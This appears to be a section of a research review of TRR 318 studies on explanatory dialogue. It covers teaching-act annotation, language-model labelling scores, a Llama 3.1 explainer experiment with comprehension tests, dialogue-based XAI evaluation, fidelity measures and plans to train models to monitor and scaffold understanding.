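### Teaching acts and newer models

Alshomary and Wachsmuth returned to the *Wired* videos with a different group, led by researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. TRR 318 funded part of the work. *Towards Modeling and Evaluating Instructional Explanations in Teacher-Student Dialogues* (Feldhus, Anagnostopoulou and colleagues, 2024) presents the first version of the new corpus, ReWIRED. *Human and LLM-based Assessment of Teaching Acts in Expert-led Explanatory Dialogues* (Anagnostopoulou, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes the expanded version, which has 130 dialogues on 26 topics.

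This time, the four annotators had teaching degrees and classroom experience. They marked nine teaching acts, including assessing prior knowledge, stating a rule or fact, comparing, and testing understanding. They could label any stretch of text instead of a whole turn, so a short check at the end of a long explanation could get its own label.

Expertise did not make the labelling much more consistent. Two annotators labelled each half of the corpus, and their agreement was 0.44, about the same as for the moves in 2022. For example, one teacher marked a passage as a statement of knowledge, while another divided it into a comparison and a generalisation. The researchers settled such disagreements by using earlier labels from non-experts as a third opinion.

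They then tested how well language models could assign the same labels. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o averaged an F1-score of 42% when it had to return its answer in JSON, a common data format, and 74% when it could write the answer as code. The best version of Gemini 1.5 reached 76%. BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, reached 84% after the researchers trained it on the annotated dialogues, and GPT-4o-mini reached 99% after similar training. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are from 2024, so the scores don't show how newer models would do without training.

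A score of 99% is strange for a task on which experienced teachers agree only moderately. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues explain that the model learned from many examples whose disputed labels had been settled, while the teachers had only instructions and a few examples. The model therefore learned how this group resolved its disagreements, which is useful for labelling more videos in the same way but does not make the labels more correct. Very similar passages in both the training and the test data could also produce a score this high, so this possibility is worth checking.

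The group also assessed the quality of the dialogues, using 13 measures from research on teaching. Some concern form, such as readability, and others concern what the teacher does, such as checking prior knowledge or giving examples after a rule. When the researchers calculated the second kind by counting labelled text, the results were noisy and did not vary consistently with the explainee's level of expertise. When they asked GPT-4o to read each dialogue and rate it from 0 to 10, the ratings varied with that level much as the teachers' own ratings did. For instance, GPT-4o gave higher ratings for checking prior knowledge when the explainee was less expert.

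This is a problem for any method that judges explanations by counting moves, since even labels from trained teachers were not enough. But the text also showed whether the expert was talking to a child, so GPT-4o's ratings may partly reflect what good teachers are supposed to do with children. Agreement with the teachers' ratings would not rule this out, because the teachers may have rated the conversation the same way.

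The teaching measures also conflict with the Reddit results. In ReWIRED, checking understanding counts as a sign of a good explanation, but on Reddit it occurs mostly in bad ones. The Reddit result rests on seventeen turns, which is weak evidence against decades of research on teaching. Still, a program trained on the Reddit scores might give an explainer a lower score for checking understanding, when a program based on the teaching measures would give a higher one. Neither corpus includes a test of what the explainees understood that could settle which is right.

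## Studies that test whether people understood

The quality scores in the Reddit corpus came from outsiders, who had to guess what each explainee had understood. Two other studies from TRR 318 tested the explainees themselves. In one, people took a quiz after a language model explained a topic to them. In the other, people were asked to predict a machine learning model's decisions.

### A language model as explainer

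For *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each participant chatted for up to 15 minutes with Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024 with 70 billion parameters. The topic was the board game *Quarto!*, the formation of black holes or the human sleep cycle. The researchers asked participants to learn as much as they could, until they felt able to explain the topic to someone else. They later excluded 23 people who had not asked about their topic, leaving 277.

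About half of the participants talked to a model with a one-sentence instruction to act as an explainer (the base condition). The other half talked to a model whose instruction also included definitions of monitoring and scaffolding and a direction to use both without mentioning them. Participants did not know that the study was about co-construction.

Before the chat, participants rated how well they knew the topic and how motivated they were to learn about it. Afterwards, they gave similar ratings and took a comprehension test of 14 agree-or-disagree statements and an enabledness test of five multiple-choice questions. They also rated how co-constructive the model had been, for example whether it had considered their understanding.

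Nobody took the tests before the chat, because the questions might have told people what to look for, and no group took the tests without chatting. The study can therefore compare the two instructions, but it can't show how much anyone learned. Some correct answers were presumably guesses, and many people could reject "Everyone needs the same amount of sleep" without any lesson.

The enabledness test also measured different things for different topics. One of the sleep questions asks for the correct order of the sleep stages, which a person can recall without being able to use that knowledge. In Buschmeier and colleagues' terms, this question is closer to a test of comprehension.

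| Average over all topics | Base instruction | Co-constructive instruction | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated comprehension before (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.5 | No |
| Self-rated comprehension after | 3.7 | 3.8 | No |
| Motivation before (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.7 | No |
| Motivation after | 3.9 | 4.0 | No |
| Perceived co-construction (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 | Yes |
| Comprehension test, correct answers | 75.1% | 74.6% | No |
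| Enabledness test, correct answers | 67.0% | 69.5% | No |

### Impressions and test results

With the longer instruction, the model's responses averaged 12.0 sentences instead of 17.8, while participants sent more messages (9.3 instead of 8.2) and stayed about a minute longer. All three differences were significant at the 5% level. Participants also rated the model's behaviour as more co-constructive. This difference was significant for black holes and sleep but not for *Quarto!*.

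The instruction barely changed the test scores. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to +3 percentage points for its effect on comprehension and about −3 to +8 points for its effect on enabledness. The upper limits correspond to less than half a statement on the comprehension test and at most two fifths of a question on the enabledness test. The study was therefore large enough to make a big average benefit unlikely, at least with this model and these tests.

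Participants' ratings of their own comprehension mostly match their test results, since neither differs overall between the conditions. Both groups rated their comprehension significantly higher after the chat than before, but the tests cannot confirm this increase. For *Quarto!*, people who had talked to the co-constructive model rated their comprehension significantly higher than the other group did (4.0 against 3.8), but did no better on the comprehension test (73.9% against 73.3%). They scored higher on enabledness (66.1% against 59.6%), but the difference was not significant. Their higher ratings may have been justified, but the study doesn't establish that.

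Fichtel and colleagues nevertheless see signs that the co-constructive behaviour helped some people. On the comprehension test, fewer participants in that condition got exactly ten statements right, while more scored higher or lower. They say enabledness shows a similar trend. But the standard deviation for comprehension rose only from 15.6 to 16.6 points, and for enabledness it fell from 23.8 to 21.9. This is weak evidence that the instruction helped some participants and hurt others.

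The correlations are not much stronger. In the co-constructive condition, participants who explained more themselves scored slightly higher on comprehension (Kendall's τ = 0.16, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). This fits earlier research in which explaining something to oneself improved learning, but people who already understand a topic also find it easier to explain. Comprehension was also slightly higher when more of the model's turns provided explanations (τ = 0.17), which gives little reason to think the model should have explained less and asked more.

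### Why the model's questions did not help more

The model asked more questions with the longer instruction. According to the labelling program, it tested prior knowledge more often, and the share of its turns that mainly provided explanations fell from 91.5% to 82.4%. Tests of understanding, which are more central to monitoring, were too rare for the researchers to report separately, though the program may also have missed some. When the researchers read nine dialogues closely, they found the model asking people to reproduce what it had just explained.

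To study scaffolding, Fichtel and colleagues checked whether the model wrote more simply after a participant signalled that they hadn't understood. They used the Gunning Fog index, which rises with longer sentences and more long words. It fell by 10.1% for sleep and 8.5% for black holes but rose by 109.4% for *Quarto!*. These averages come from only 14 exchanges, two of them about *Quarto!*, and vary widely. Readability is also a narrow measure of scaffolding, because a good example can make an answer longer but easier to understand.

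The nine dialogues show more clearly what went wrong. One participant in the base condition received a long answer about black holes and replied, "Yeah, this is a lot can we take it bit by bit". In the co-constructive condition, the model checked a *Quarto!* player's understanding, as instructed, by asking them to think of a move that looks bad but is good strategy. The player answered, "I have another question, excuse me", and asked about something else. If the model were scored by how many questions it asked, this one would still count in its favor.

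The researchers suspect the model was not good enough at co-construction, so they do not take the result as evidence against co-construction itself. Their view is reasonable because earlier studies of adaptive tutoring found benefits. It also means the experiment tested an instruction to co-construct more than co-construction itself. Llama 3.1 is far behind today's models, which may follow the same instruction much better, so the study provides little evidence of what language models can do now.

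### Predicting what a model will do

The second experiment dealt with explanations of an AI system's decisions, the usual subject of XAI. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people understand a model better when they can choose their own questions about it. All four authors worked at Bielefeld, and the last author, Cimiano, is one of INF's two leaders. TRR 318's project B01, which developed a dialogue-based approach to explaining machine learning models, funded the experiment, so it is not an INF output.

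The model predicted from a person's age, occupation and other attributes whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants judged ten people's incomes without any explanation, which measured their intuition.
2. They studied the model's predictions for ten more people, with explanations. After each one they predicted the model's output for a slightly altered version of that person.
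3. They saw the original ten people again and predicted what the model would say about each, without help.

In the second phase, one group received a report with all the explanations at once. The other group clicked on questions in a chat window, such as which attributes mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed.

Both groups started with similar intuitions (p = 0.39), but the chat group predicted the model's behavior significantly better at the end (p = 0.004). The published test statistic implies that a random member of the chat group would outscore a random member of the report group about 65% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the model, so a survey of their impressions would not have shown the benefit.

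Satisfaction is an even less direct measure. A person can be happy with an explanation because it is short, polite or flattering, but their feelings don't affect whether their prediction about the model is right. The people in the chat group who predicted best asked especially often what would happen if a single attribute changed. Yet both the best and the worst performers rated the answers to this question least useful.

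Prediction is also an imperfect measure of understanding. If a model behaves as common sense would suggest, people can predict its decisions without having learned anything, which is why the researchers measured intuition first. People may also predict correctly without being able to say why the model made its decisions, so Mindlin and colleagues describe the final score as a measure of deep enabledness, not comprehension.

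The exclusions are a greater concern. The researchers recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded, among others, people who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", a random attribute that played no part in the model's predictions. The researchers took this as a sign of inattention, but these people may have misunderstood the model. Removing them could hide the failures that the experiment was meant to detect.

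The chat was also limited as a dialogue, because the program answered only fixed questions and did not monitor what anyone understood. The experiment supports only one part of co-construction, letting people choose what to ask.

### Technical measures

Many XAI researchers evaluate explanations without asking anyone to read them. They often measure fidelity, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does. One way to test this is to change the inputs listed as important in the explanation and see whether the model's prediction changes. Researchers may also measure continuity, which means that similar cases get similar explanations. For example, two loan applicants whose incomes differ by one euro, and whom the model treats alike, should receive similar reasons.

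Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications that introduce or use technical measures, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Terminology also varies. The paper's 2025 preprint notes that other authors call continuity "stability" or "robustness". "Consistency" can mean that a method gives the same explanation when run twice, or that different models trained on the same data get similar explanations, so two papers can both report good consistency but have measured different things.

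An explanation's fidelity doesn't guarantee that people will understand it, or vice versa. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. The bank could send her a table with the exact weight of each of 200 coded variables, which would be faithful, but she might not understand it at all. If the bank instead told her that her income was too low, she would understand at once and could answer any question about the explanation, but it would be false. If the bank told every rejected applicant the same thing, its explanations would even have perfect continuity.

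A prediction test might expose the false explanation, because the applicant would expect a higher income to change the decision. But if most people with high incomes live in postcodes that the model favours, she would usually predict correctly for the wrong reason. The test would have to include high earners from postcodes the model disfavours and low earners from postcodes it favours. Even then, a wrong prediction could mean either that the explanation was false or that she had misread it, so researchers need to measure fidelity separately.

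People cannot judge an explanation's fidelity just by looking at it. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that marks the parts of a photograph that led a model to recognise a bird. If the marked area looks wrong, the model may have relied on the wrong part of the picture, or the heatmap may misrepresent a model that works well. Dembinsky and colleagues still regard studies with people as the gold standard for whether explanations help people, so these studies and measures of fidelity complement each other.

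None of INF's known publications combines a technical measure such as fidelity with a test of explainees. L3S's description of the planned methods does not mention fidelity to a model either. The study by Fichtel and colleagues comes closest, as it reports readability scores and counts of dialogue moves as well as tests of understanding, but it reports them separately. Its topics, *Quarto!* and black holes, also involve no AI decision that an explanation could reflect faithfully. The equivalent measure would be factual accuracy, which the researchers did not score. If Llama explained a rule incorrectly, a participant who understood the explanation perfectly would have lost marks.

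### Shared measures across the centre

Paderborn University's record of the language model study credits INF, projects A04, B01, B03 and C04, and the centre's public outreach project. All three research areas therefore contributed to one study with one set of tests. This is good evidence of collaboration, but not evidence that any of these projects later used the same tests in its own work.

The tests mostly came from outside INF's publications. Fichtel and colleagues adapted the understanding tests from a *Quarto!* questionnaire by Lutz Terfloth and Michael Schaffer, and a physicist and the head of a sleep laboratory checked the versions for the other topics. The items on perceived co-construction came from scales by the psychologist Heike Buhl and her colleagues. Project A01 published such scales in September 2025, including *Scales manual WP 2.2* by Buhl, Herrmann and Bolinger. INF's research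 supplied the program that labelled the turns. The INF study was useful in combining these measures, but it did not set a standard for them.

Several projects also wrote their own annotation rules. A01 had a preliminary coding scheme (2023) for the content of *Quarto!* explanations, with categories for tactical hints and for general features such as the game's duration. A02, the project on monitoring understanding, published the rules for MUNDEX, its corpus of people explaining a board game face to face, in *Annotation Schemes Project A02* (Lazarov, Türk and colleagues, 2025). The university's catalogue credits this publication to A02 alone. *MUNDEX Annotations* (Buschmeier, Grimminger and colleagues, 2025) includes the labels but not the videos, to protect the participants' privacy.

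INF's annotators marked what a turn does, for instance signalling non-understanding. In MUNDEX, explainees instead watched a video of their own conversation straight afterwards and said what they had understood at each point. In *Predicting States of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions Using Cognitive Load-Related Linguistic Cues*, Wang, Türk and colleagues (2026) used 642 such moments from 21 conversations, divided into understanding, partial understanding, non-understanding and misunderstanding.

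They trained a German language model to tell the four states apart. It was right 77% of the time from the text alone and 82% when it also received measures of how predictable and complex the explainer's speech was and how much the explainee's gaze varied. Guessing at random would give 25%. The text for each moment included the utterances before and after it, so neighbouring moments could share text. If such neighbours ended up in both the training and test data, the scores are too high.

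Misunderstanding was the hardest state to predict. This may be partly because the explainees labelled their own states, and people can report a misunderstanding only after they notice it. Someone who left the conversation with a false belief would probably have labelled that moment "understanding". Video recall is closer to the explainee's experience than an outsider's rating, but it doesn't replace a test of what the explainee understood.

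A02 studies gaze, gestures and tone of voice, so it needs labels that a scheme for written turns lacks. It could still follow common rules for storing its data, so its separate scheme does not show that INF's guidelines failed. The projects also shared concepts and people. TRR 318's *Project A02* lists several of INF's papers on definitions among its own publications, and Mindlin and colleagues interpreted their scores with the centre's notion of enabledness. Better evidence of a shared standard would be two projects labelling the same conversations with the same scheme, or reporting the same test for different kinds of explanation. The record contains shared definitions and joint studies, but neither of these.

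### Training models to monitor and scaffold

Project C07, which runs from January 2026 to June 2029, works on the weaknesses that Fichtel and colleagues found. TRR 318's *Project C07* lists Ngonga Ngomo and Wachsmuth as leaders and Spliethöver, joint first author of the language model study, among the staff. The researchers plan to train language models to monitor and scaffold, instead of describing these tasks in a prompt.

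The training is meant to teach a model to track the state of the dialogue, including what the user has understood and what is still unclear. A retrieval system will then use that state to choose which background knowledge to give the model, according to Paderborn University. With the *Quarto!* player who wanted to ask something else, such a model should postpone its own question and look up what the player needs.

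The project will need a suitable training signal. Rewarding a model for asking questions might teach it to interrupt people more often, and rewarding it for high user ratings might teach it to seem attentive. Tests of understanding are a better guide, but running them after every conversation is slow and expensive. A fair evaluation would also compare the trained model with a current model given a good prompt, and would test people before and after they talk to the trained model.
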